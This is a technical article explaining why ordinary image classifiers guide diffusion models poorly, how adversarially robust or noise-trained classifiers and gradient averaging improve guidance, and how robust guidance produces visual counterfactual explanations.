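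## Why does an ordinary classifier add adversarial noise to a guided image?

An ordinary classifier can guide a diffusion model badly for several reasons. It was trained only on clean images, but most images in the diffusion process are noisy. Guidance uses the gradients of its probabilities, which its training doesn't directly correct. Among image changes of the same size, those that raise its score most also tend to lie off the data manifold. Fixing one of these problems, such as by giving the classifier a denoised estimate of each noisy image, can leave the others unsolved.

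### Classifiers trained without noise

In their 2025 paper, Vaeth and colleagues measured how noise affects a classifier that was not trained on it. They trained two copies of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, to predict whether a photograph in the CelebA collection of celebrity faces has the label "female". One copy was trained on clean images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the other on the same images after a random number of steps of a 400-step noising process. Vaeth and colleagues call the noise-trained copy "robust".

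By step 100, the ordinary copy's accuracy has fallen to chance, but people can usually still make out a face. The image keeps 88% of its contrast at that step, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.48 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1.

Accuracy does not show how the output changes from one step to the next, which matters more for guidance. To measure this, Vaeth and colleagues took a photograph, added the same noise pattern at the strengths of two neighbouring steps, and compared the results. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits, their two measures are

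$$S_l=\frac{\|f(x_t)-f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|},\qquad S_g=\frac{\|\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}.$$

$S_l$ measures how much a small change in the image changes the logits, and $S_g$ measures how much it changes the gradient. When $S_g$ is high, guidance would push the image in different directions at successive steps. The ordinary copy of the classifier was far more sensitive than the noise-trained one on both measures.

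Vaeth and colleagues then gave the ordinary copy the denoised estimate, which restored its high accuracy even on noisy images. Its gradient sensitivity also fell substantially but stayed above that of the noise-trained copy.

$S_g$ is a rough measure. Multiplying all the logits by ten would multiply $S_g$ by ten without changing the direction of any logit's gradient. $S_g$ also uses the gradients of the logits, while guidance uses the gradient of a log-probability. The two can differ greatly.

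### Accurate probabilities with arbitrary slopes

A classifier can give the right probabilities for every image and still have useless gradients, because the training loss depends on the output at each image, not on how the output changes nearby. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) demonstrated this in two ways, only one of which matters for guidance.

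The better-known demonstration is the effect mentioned earlier, of adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then gives class $y$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x)+q(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+q(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

because the factor $e^{q(x)}$ cancels. The accuracy and loss therefore stay the same, while the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla q(x)$, which can be any pattern at all.

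Kawar and colleagues reproduce this proof in an appendix and extend it to classifiers of noisy images. They conclude that ordinary training is indifferent to arbitrary changes in a classifier's gradients, and they give this as a reason to distrust such gradients in guidance. But the gradient that guidance uses is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla f_y(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla f_j(x).$$

Adding $q$ to every logit adds $\nabla q$ to the first term and subtracts $\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla q$, which is also $\nabla q$ because the probabilities sum to one. The two cancel, so the guidance gradient does not change. Srinivas and Fleuret note in the original paper that the gradient of the loss does not change either. They were criticizing the use of logit gradients to mark the important pixels in an image, and their argument does apply to visualizations that maximise a logit instead of a probability.

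Kawar and colleagues also argue that adversarial training rules out this kind of manipulation, because the attack depends on the classifier's gradients. Their argument fails when the same function is added to every logit. The addition doesn't change the probabilities at any image, attacked or not, so it doesn't change the attack or the adversarial loss either.

The other demonstration, in Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix, does reach guidance. It adds a low, rapid ripple to the loss itself. For a single pixel value $x_1$, the change to the log-probability of $y$ could be

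$$0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_1),$$

with a matching adjustment to the other classes so that the probabilities still sum to one. The ripple moves the log-probability by at most 0.01, so a probability of 0.80 never rises above about 0.808. Its slope is $10\cos(1000\,x_1)$, which ranges from −10 to 10. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one full wave takes up less than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. A ripple can also run along any pattern of pixels instead of a single one, and the gradient then gains up to ten times that pattern.

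The loss therefore does not rule out gradients that consist mostly of noise. This ripple would barely change even the exact adversarial loss, because it changes the loss by at most 0.01 anywhere within the attack's radius. The example shows that such gradients are possible, but not that real networks contain ripples like these.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, studied how the ripple affects guided diffusion. They measured a classifier's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities, the part of the usual training loss that a better classifier could remove. In a simulation with 50 input dimensions, they multiplied the true probability by a ripple of frequency $n$ and height $1/n$ over part of the input space. As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the divergence fell from about $2\times10^{-3}$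 to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. With a height of $1/\sqrt n$, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error grew from about 4 to 300.

Sahu and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the classifier is smooth enough. Their conditions limit the length of its gradient and its curvature to what the true probabilities satisfy. A divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ then keeps the mean squared error of the gradient to the order of

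$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at step $t$. The guarantee becomes weaker as the noise recedes. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies: good calibration implies a good guidance gradient only if the classifier is smooth.

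Experiments with trained networks also suggest that gradients can vary widely at nearly the same accuracy. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits, using the same layers but different activation functions, smooth in one and kinked in the other. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth network had much shorter gradients but was the better guide. A separate classifier, trained on clean digits, recognised the intended digit more often in the smooth network's samples.

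Srinivas and Fleuret found a larger gap on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with a penalty on the length of its gradient, and another with a penalty designed to make its gradient a worse match for the distribution of real images. The two networks had similar accuracies, 76.6% and 74.9%. Srinivas and Fleuret then started from random inputs and followed each network's gradient towards a class. An independent classifier assigned 80.1% of the first network's images to the intended class but only 16.4% of the second's, compared with 59.5% for a network trained with neither penalty. None of the images looked realistic. Because this experiment followed logit gradients, part of the gap may come from a component shared by all the logits, which would not affect guidance.

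### The cheapest way to raise the score

A ripple in the log-probability can make the gradient wrong, but following it gains almost nothing because the log-probability soon falls again. Adversarial directions raise the log-probability steadily over a distance. The off-manifold account explains where these directions come from. Ordinary training does little to reduce a classifier's response to changes that never occur in natural images, as in the two-pixel example.

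Split the gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. For small changes, raising the log-probability by an amount $\Delta$ takes a change of length

$$\frac{\Delta}{\|g\|}\ \text{ along the full gradient, or }\ \frac{\Delta}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|}\ \text{ along the manifold.}$$

If the on-manifold component $g_{\text{on}}$ makes up 1% of the gradient's squared length, a change that stays on the manifold has to be ten times as long as a step along the gradient to have the same effect on the classifier's output. Guidance follows the gradient, which is by definition the direction that changes the output most for a given step length, so 99% of each step's squared length goes into changes that no natural image would show.

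One might expect the diffusion model to remove these changes, since it is trained to turn noisy images into natural ones. It does remove some of them. When the classifier receives the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)=J^\top\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the estimate with respect to the noisy image. For an ideal denoiser, which outputs the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$,

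$$J=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

The covariance describes how those possible clean images differ. If they never differ in some direction, multiplying by $J^\top$ removes the gradient's component in that direction. An ideal denoiser would therefore filter out changes that are strictly off the manifold.

This filter is not enough, likely for several reasons. A real denoiser is a neural network whose training loss constrains its noise predictions but not the slopes in $J$. Natural images also vary in fine detail such as fur, grass and camera grain, so even an ideal denoiser lets through faint changes in texture, and an ordinary classifier may respond strongly to them. Backpropagating through the denoiser makes this worse because the resulting gradient favours the changes that survive denoising. The guidance term is also added after the diffusion model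 makes its prediction at each step, so whatever it adds in the last steps stays in the finished image.

In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward a species of bird, applying the classifier to the denoised estimate. They recorded the classifier's loss at every step and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of the bird. The loss fluctuated in the early steps and then dropped quickly. It also reached a low level in a case where the guidance failed, so the classifier's gradient had lowered the loss without producing the intended content.

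Shen and colleagues tested the classifiers' gradients without a diffusion model by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 gradient steps towards the class "cock" or "goldfinch". An adversarially trained classifier and a noise-trained one both produced images that resembled the target, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not.

They explain the advantage of noise training by smoothness. If a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, then its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ has a slope of at most

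$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma_t^2}}\approx\frac{0.8\,C}{\sigma_t}.$$

The limit is about $1.6\,C$ for $\sigma_t=0.5$ but about $80\,C$ for $\sigma_t=0.01$, so the protection is strong under heavy noise and weak near the end of the process, when fine detail forms. The limit applies to the averaged loss, which a noise-trained network only approximates.

This may explain why Kawar and colleagues saw clearly visible adversarial noise even with a classifier trained on noisy images. They set Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance classifier to the noise level of clean images and took seven gradient steps from a photograph towards another class. A classifier with the same architecture, trained adversarially on noisy images, produced less adversarial noise and more features of the target class.

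Shen and colleagues also tried to improve an ordinary classifier's gradient without retraining. They made ten copies of the denoised estimate with random shifts, changes of size and colour, and missing patches, then averaged the gradient over the copies. Averaging tends to cancel patterns that work only at exact pixel positions, but not large shapes. In the test without a diffusion model, the colour and shape of the target bird began to appear. Shen and colleagues still concluded that adversarial gradients cannot be completely eliminated without training.

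### Visible noise and unchanged images

Adversarial guidance can add visible noise to an image or leave it looking almost the same. The noise becomes visible when the guidance is strong relative to the denoising. In an extreme case, Vaeth and colleagues guided their face model with the ordinary classifier applied directly to the noisy images. The gradient disrupted the denoising process so much that it never recovered, and they obtained no usable samples.

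Guidance barely changes the picture when a faint pattern is enough to change the classifier's answer. Augustin and colleagues guided a diffusion model with an ordinary Swin Transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier. Starting from a photograph of a ladybug, they obtained a picture that looked almost the same but that the classifier labelled "weevil" with a probability of 0.99. When they started from a ringlet butterfly and targeted "monarch", the picture again changed very little, and the probability reached only 0.47. Using the denoised estimate did not prevent either result.

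An image that looks unchanged is more misleading than a noisy one. Anyone can see that the noisy image is wrong, but one that looks unchanged and has a probability of 0.99 counts as a success if only the guiding classifier is used to evaluate it.

Once the classifier assigns a high probability to the target, the gradient also becomes very short. With two classes, $y$ and $j$,

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\big(1-p(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla\big(f_y(x)-f_j(x)\big).$$

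If the last factor stays the same, the gradient is 50 times shorter at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an overconfident classifier's probability for one class approaches 1 too early, so the guidance vanishes and the diffusion model finishes the picture almost as if it had no classifier.

Scaling each gradient to unit length prevents this. Augustin and colleagues divide the gradient by its own length and multiply it by the length of the diffusion model's predicted mean $\mu_\theta$. Leaving out the term that keeps the picture close to the original, the mean then shifts by

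$$C_c\,\Sigma\,\|\mu_\theta\|\,\frac{\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)\|},$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. They introduced this scaling so that the same settings would work for different images and classifiers. It also means that guidance continues at full strength after the classifier has reached 0.99.

Scaling the gradient to unit length doesn't change its direction, so a meaningless direction stays meaningless. The scaling may even amplify errors. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so random effects of training can easily dominate it. Scaling then makes those effects as strong as a real signal would be.

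The method that produced the ladybug picture already used this scaling, so a vanishing gradient cannot explain why the picture changed so little. More likely, the steps mostly added patterns too fine to notice, later denoising removed some of them, and the closeness term pulled the rest of the picture back towards the original. A larger $C_c$ would probably have made the patterns visible without making them look like a weevil.

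### Averaging the gradient over steps

If an ordinary classifier's gradient changes erratically from step to step, averaging it over many steps should bring out whatever stays constant. Vaeth and colleagues first tried this in *GradCheck* (2024), on their synthetic images of four kinds of sports ball. They used a 1,000-step diffusion model with unit-length scaling and guided it toward baseballs.

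The cosine of the angle between successive guidance vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and, in a space with so many dimensions, close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was high throughout the process with the noise-trained classifier, but close to 0 for most of the process with the ordinary classifier, as it would be for random vectors.

The experiment used Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, to steady the gradients. Adam divides a moving average of each gradient entry by the square root of a moving average of that entry's square. The table shows results for 64 images per setting. Accuracy is the share of images that the guiding classifier itself assigned to "baseball". Distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance from real training pictures of baseballs, so lower is better.

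| Guiding classifier | Treatment of the gradient | Accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | None | 96.9 | 26.6 |
| Noise-trained | Denoised estimate | 81.3 | 38.1 |
| Noise-trained | Adam | 92.2 | 26.6 |
| Noise-trained | Both | 78.1 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary | None | 15.6 | 126.5 |
| Ordinary | Denoised estimate | 39.1 | 103.3 |
| Ordinary | Adam | 15.6 | 127.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 85.9 | 24.3 |

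Adam alone made the ordinary classifier's gradients steadier but left the accuracy at 15.6%, below the 25% expected by chance, so steady gradients are not necessarily meaningful. The denoised estimate supplied some information about the class, and Adam's averaging made that information usable. Together, the two treatments brought the ordinary classifier close to the noise-trained one, although 64 images are too few to measure small differences reliably. The same treatments made the noise-trained classifier a worse guide, which Vaeth and colleagues attribute to smoothing gradients that were already good.

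In the 2025 study, Vaeth and colleagues compared Adam with a plain moving average,

$$v_t=0.99\,v_{t-1}+0.01\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $v_{t-1}$ is the average from the previous step. If the gradients consist of a constant part and independent noise, this average eventually reduces the noise to about 7% of its size and leaves the constant part intact. The average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for this. Guidance is therefore weak at the beginning, when the image is almost pure noise and the gradient is least reliable. After ten steps the gradients have a combined weight of less than 10%, and it takes 69 steps to reach half.

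With this average and the denoised estimate, the ordinary face classifier's $S_g$ matched that of the noise-trained one over the less noisy half of the process. However, much of the improvement comes from the averaging formula itself, which moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference between the new gradient and the old average, so it changes slowly whatever the gradients contain. The linear classifier in the two-pixel example has an $S_g$ of exactly zero because its gradient is the same everywhere, but that gradient points almost entirely off the manifold. Averaging also doesn't remove an adversarial direction that persists from step to step.

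Adam did worse than the plain average on $S_g$, especially at high noise levels, even though it had produced very steady directions in *GradCheck*. The cosine used to measure steadiness ignores the length of the gradient, but $S_g$ depends on it, and Adam's division makes small gradients longer.

The generated samples are better evidence than either measure. On CelebA, Vaeth and colleagues generated 50,176 pictures per setting. With strong enough guidance, the denoised estimate alone was sufficient for the guiding classifier to label the pictures "female" consistently. Adding the plain average gave the lowest Fréchet distance to real pictures of the class, 13.9, which was better than the noise-trained classifier's best result.

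The test was repeated on pictures of sports balls, this time with three kinds, and on 256 by 256 pixel faces from CelebA-HQ, with a diffusion model that another group had trained. On the sports balls, guidance raised the share of pictures classified as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the distance to real pictures of baseballs from 155.2 to 18.5. On the larger faces, the classifier assigned more than 99% of the pictures to "female", and the distance to real pictures of that class fell by 7.5 points.

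The guiding classifier again measured the accuracy, so adversarial examples would count as successes. The Fréchet distance is computed with a separate network and is harder to lower by accident. An unguided model draws all three kinds of ball, and adding a faint pattern to tennis balls would be unlikely to reduce the distance to real baseballs from 155.2 to 18.5. An ordinary classifier can evidently add real features of a class when the classes are simple and clearly different, its input is denoised, and its gradients are averaged.

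The result for the larger faces is harder to interpret because Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered, which could mean a small realistic edit or an adversarial one. The fall in distance suggests at least some real change. They did not have an independent classifier label the pictures, and they did not compare their method with guidance from an adversarially trained classifier.

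## What changes when the guiding classifier is itself robust?

A robust classifier can guide a diffusion model with its own gradient, so the method needs no second classifier and the picture shows what the robust classifier responds to. Augustin and colleagues tried this on the two photographs that had barely changed under an ordinary Swin Transformer. Guidance from a robust ResNet-50 turned the ladybug into a recognisable weevil and the ringlet into a recognisable monarch, each with a probability of 1.00.

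Kawar and colleagues also guided a diffusion model with a robust classifier in 2022, but their goal was to generate better images rather than explanations. They measured how much robust gradients improve image quality, while Augustin and colleagues showed what the diffusion model adds once the classifier is robust.

### Training a robust classifier on noisy images

A robust classifier trained on clean images has the same difficulty with the noisy images of the diffusion process as an ordinary one. Kawar and colleagues avoided the denoised estimate by training a new classifier directly on noisy images, with the timestep $t$ as an extra input. They used the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance classifier and trained it from scratch on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Each training image goes through four steps:

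1. Pick a random timestep $t$ and add the corresponding amount of Gaussian noise, which gives $x_t$.
2. Attack $x_t$ with projected gradient descent, using at most seven steps of length 0.083 and keeping the total change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image under its correct label.

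Stopping early matters because a full attack on an already noisy image can overwhelm a classifier that has only begun to learn. At the start of training, a classifier with 1,000 classes gets almost every image wrong, so the attack stops before changing anything and the classifier learns from the unaltered noisy images. As the classifier improves, fooling it takes more steps and the training examples become harder. The attack also leaves unchanged any images that are too noisy for the classifier to recognise.

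The noise is typically more than 200 times as large as the largest permitted attack. A colour image of this size has 49,152 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a typical length of about 111. The attack still has an effect because of its direction, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues.

### Image quality on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues compared their classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained one, so the experiment measures what adversarial training adds to noise training. The difference from a classifier trained only on clean images could well be larger. Kawar's team generated 50,000 images with each method. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images within the range of generated ones.

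| Guidance | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) comes from using guidance at all. A robust classifier improves FID a little more, raises precision, and lowers recall.

The lower recall comes from stronger guidance. Kawar and colleagues used each classifier at the scale that gave it the best FID, which was $s=1$ for the robust one and $s=0.5$ for the noise-trained one. With both at $s=1$, the robust classifier had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.56, compared with 0.80 and 0.53 for the noise-trained one. The robust classifier did at least as well on both measures at all five scales they tried. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust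 classifier, 7.62 with the noise-trained one and 7.67 without guidance, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

They consider the robust classifier's preference for $s=1$ a sign of better gradients, since $s=1$ is the theoretically correct scale. That argument holds for an unconditional diffusion model, but theirs already receives the class label. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)^s\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1+s},$$

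so guiding a conditional model at scale $s$ amounts to guiding an unconditional one at scale $1+s$. The scale that would reproduce the true distribution of the class is therefore zero. The class label also limits what these pictures can say about the classifier, because a goldfinch in them may come largely from the diffusion model's own knowledge of goldfinches.

### Can classifier gradients fool the quality measure?

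FID is itself computed with a classifier, Inception V3. If $m_r$ and $C_r$ are the mean and covariance of that network's features on real pictures, and $m_g$ and $C_g$ are the same for generated ones, then

$$\text{FID}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID improves whenever the Inception features of generated images move closer to those of real images, even if a person can't see the change. Ho and Salimans pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance resembles a gradient-based attack on an image classifier. Since such attacks often work on other networks too, guidance might improve FID partly by acting as an attack on Inception.

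"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" reports an FID of 2.43 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels without using classifier gradients. This shows that a low FID does not require an adversarial attack on a classifier, but it does not establish how much of the improvement from classifier guidance is real.

*BIGRoC* (2021), which uses a classifier's gradients to refine pictures that a generator has already finished, provides some evidence. On 50,000 pictures from Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, refinement with a robust classifier lowered the FID from 2.97 to 2.53, while the noise-trained guidance classifier lowered it to 2.77 and an ordinary ResNet-50 raised it to 3.19. If any classifier's gradients could lower the FID by fooling the Inception network used to compute it, the ordinary ResNet-50 should have lowered it too.

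Guidance from a non-robust classifier can also lower FID. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* guided the same kind of ImageNet model with an ordinary ResNet applied to the denoised estimate. The method also smoothed the ResNet's activation functions and adjusted the direction and timing of the guidance. On 10,000 pictures, the FID was 5.19, compared with 8.27 for Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier. FID rises when computed on fewer pictures, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. The concern about fooling Inception applies most to good scores from an ordinary classifier like this one.

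Kawar and colleagues also ran a survey, because human judgement does not depend on Inception. They sampled 200 class labels and generated two images for each from the same random seed, one guided by the robust classifier and one by the noise-trained classifier. For each pair, between 19 and 36 people answered the question "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" They could also say the two were the same.

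Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the noise-trained one. Among people who chose a side, a majority preferred the robust classifier in 123 pairs and the noise-trained one in 63, with 14 ties. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. In the pairs where the noise-trained classifier did better, its pictures mostly had better lighting, colour saturation or focus.

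People can therefore see the improvement, which makes it hard to dismiss as an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID. But the survey left out unguided pictures, so it does not show whether people would also see a difference corresponding to the much larger drop in FID from 5.91 to 2.97. It also compared the classifiers at different guidance scales. Stronger guidance produces more typical examples of a class, so some of the preference may be due to typicality rather than robust gradients.

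### Editing a photograph with a robust classifier alone

A robust classifier can also produce a counterfactual without any diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) did this by changing the pixels directly within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, refined the method. For an original photograph $x_{\text{orig}}$ and a target class $k$, they look for

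$$\max_{x}\;\log p(k\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_{\text{orig}}\|_p\le r,$$

with every pixel value kept in its valid range. This is the same problem that an attacker solves, only with a much larger radius, and it gives a meaningful edit only if the classifier is robust.

The exponent $p$ determines where the edit goes. Boreiko and colleagues take repeated steps towards the permitted image that would raise the score most if the classifier were linear. Apart from the limits on pixel values, that image changes pixel value $i$ by an amount proportional to

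$$|g_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for it. Suppose the gradient is ten times as large on an animal as on the grass behind it. For $p=2$, the Euclidean distance, the animal changes ten times as much as the grass, and since there is a lot of grass, the edit spreads over the whole picture. For $p=1.5$ the ratio is 100 to 1, and the edit concentrates on the animal. As $p$ approaches 1, only the pixels with the largest gradients change, and they take on extreme, unnatural colours.

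Boreiko and colleagues chose $p=1.5$. In a study with 18 machine-learning researchers and 94 images, participants judged 38.2% of the $p=1.5$ edits realistic, compared with 33.8% for $p=2$ and 23.5% for $p=1$. They found meaningful features of the target class about equally often for $p=1.5$ (63.1%) and $p=2$ (64.0%).

Another weakness of FID is that an edit that changes nothing scores well, because the original is a real photograph. The comparison of classifiers therefore also included edits of unusual images from outside the normal ImageNet distribution, which need visible changes to look like ordinary members of a class. On these, the FID was 50.3 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 22.6 for a robust one. On normal test photographs the gap was smaller, at 9.4 versus 6.9.

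The FID also depended on the kind of attack the classifier was trained against. Averaged over both sets of images, it was 23.8 for a network trained against per-pixel attacks and 16.4 for one trained against Euclidean attacks. Briefly fine-tuning the second network against several kinds of attack lowered its FID to 14.8.

Accuracy under attack did not by itself predict good edits. On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained network with 71.4% accuracy under a Euclidean attack made minimal edits with few features of the target class. The network with the highest accuracy under that attack (81.7%) produced less realistic edits than a version trained further against several attacks, which scored 79.2%. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that the most strongly regularised networks do not have the most readable gradients.

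### Do the edits describe the robust classifier?

Since pixel-space edits involve no other model, anything they add comes from the classifier. When Boreiko and colleagues edited photographs towards the apple class "Granny Smith", text-like marks kept appearing. They checked the class's 1,300 training pictures and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the stock-photo agency iStockphoto.

They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. With the watermark, only 43.8% of the pictures that the robust network labelled "Granny Smith" really showed one, down from 61.1%. So the edits had revealed a feature that affects the classifier's decisions on other photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the figure also fell, from 90.3% to 53.2%.

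Edits towards "white shark" often contained grids instead of a shark, while edits towards "tiger shark" showed the animal. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the diver's protective cage.

### Adding a diffusion model

Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), a method by Augustin and colleagues, uses guided denoising instead of editing pixels directly. It uses an unconditional diffusion model so that the class information comes only from the classifier. The diffusion process has 200 steps, and denoising starts from the photograph with noise added to the level of step 100.

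The classifier sees the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ at each step, and its gradient is combined with that of an $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values:

$$u=C_c\,\frac{\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)\|}-C_d\,\frac{\nabla\|\hat x_0-x_{\text{orig}}\|_1}{\|\nabla\|\hat x_0-x_{\text{orig}}\|_1\|}.$$

The mean of the next denoising step then shifts by $\Sigma\,\|\mu_\theta\|\,u$. Augustin and colleagues use $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ for every image and classifier.

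The $\ell_1$ distance keeps the edit concentrated in a few places. Its gradient has the same size at every changed pixel value, however small the change. At the chosen settings, and ignoring the effect of backpropagating through the denoiser, the classifier outweighs this pull toward the original only where its own gradient exceeds 1.5 times its root-mean-square size. Small, scattered changes therefore tend to disappear, while changes where the classifier's gradient is strong remain. This suits robust classifiers, whose gradients are large in relatively few places.

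### Comparison on one robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues compared three methods on the robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues had trained further against several attacks. The methods were DVCE, the pixel-space edits with $p=1.5$, and Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method by Avrahami and colleagues. Blended Diffusion normally changes only a masked region, so Augustin's team applied it to the whole picture. It used the same diffusion model as DVCE, but without the unit-length scaling.

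They also changed how they computed FID so that unedited photographs would no longer score well. They split the ImageNet classes into two sets, edited photographs from each set towards related classes in the other, and compared the results with real pictures from the target set. Unedited photographs have an FID of 41.5 on this test.

For the human ratings, 20 machine-learning researchers looked at the original next to the three edits. They marked which edits had meaningful features of the target class, which looked realistic, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. The perceptual distance in the table is LPIPS, and lower values mean the edit stayed closer to the original.

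| | DVCE | Pixel-space edits | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean probability of the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Perceptual distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Judged meaningful (%) | 62.0 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Judged realistic (%) | 34.7 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
| Judged subtle (%) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

DVCE had the best FID and the most meaningful edits. Participants judged Blended Diffusion's pictures realistic more often, but Augustin and colleagues explain that participants rated realism regardless of whether the picture showed the target class. For example, Blended Diffusion left a photograph of a siamang almost unchanged when the target class was gorilla, and 80% of participants found the result realistic but only 20% found it meaningful. Participants judged only about a third of DVCE's pictures realistic, so combining a robust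 gradient with a diffusion model still often leaves visible flaws.

### What the classifier and the diffusion model each contribute

All three methods in this comparison used the same robust classifier, so the differences between them come from other parts of the methods. The pixel-space edits contained meaningful features in nearly half of the judgements without a diffusion model, so those features must come from the robust gradient. DVCE's lower FID suggests that the diffusion model mainly contributes realistic texture and shape. Blended Diffusion had both a robust classifier and a diffusion model but did worst on meaningful features, so how they are combined matters too. The ladybug and ringlet examples, where only the classifier changed, provide the evidence that the gradient must be robust.

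The same division of labour appears in medical imaging. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, applied DVCE to photographs of the retina. Earlier pixel-space edits had led a robust classifier to classify diseased eyes as healthy by covering the lesions with blood vessels that the classifier associated with health but that look unlike those in any real retina. A diffusion model trained on retinal images discourages such vessels. Because their robust classifiers were considerably less accurate than ordinary ones, Ilanchezian and colleagues used cone projection to combine gradients from both kinds of classifier.

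The added realism makes the picture harder to interpret as evidence about the classifier. Adding noise up to the halfway step destroys fine detail, and the diffusion model generates new detail in its place, so some differences from the original would appear even without guidance. DVCE changes pixels about two and a half times as much in total as the pixel-space edits do, but the comparison includes no unguided run, so we can't tell how much of this the classifier caused. Boreiko and colleagues chose to work directly on pixels for this reason.

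DVCE revealed the same faults in the robust ResNet-50 as the pixel-space edits had, adding text for "Granny Smith" and cages for "white shark". The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so the link between the class and the fault most likely came from the classifier. Training the diffusion model on ImageNet may still have helped it draw the text and cages, since ImageNet contains the same watermarked apples and shark cages.

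### Robust guidance in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) takes robust gradients beyond fixed lists of classes by using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The experiment changes an image's pixels directly to match a description, over 1,000 steps and without a diffusion model. Even ordinary CLIP produced interpretable pictures when gradients were averaged over 32 randomly altered views at each step, but robust versions produced better ones with much less fine-grained noise. Robustness still helps, then, after averaging has removed some of the adversarial patterns. In 2022, Kawar and colleagues had suggested extending their method to CLIP because it can guide diffusion models that generate pictures from text.

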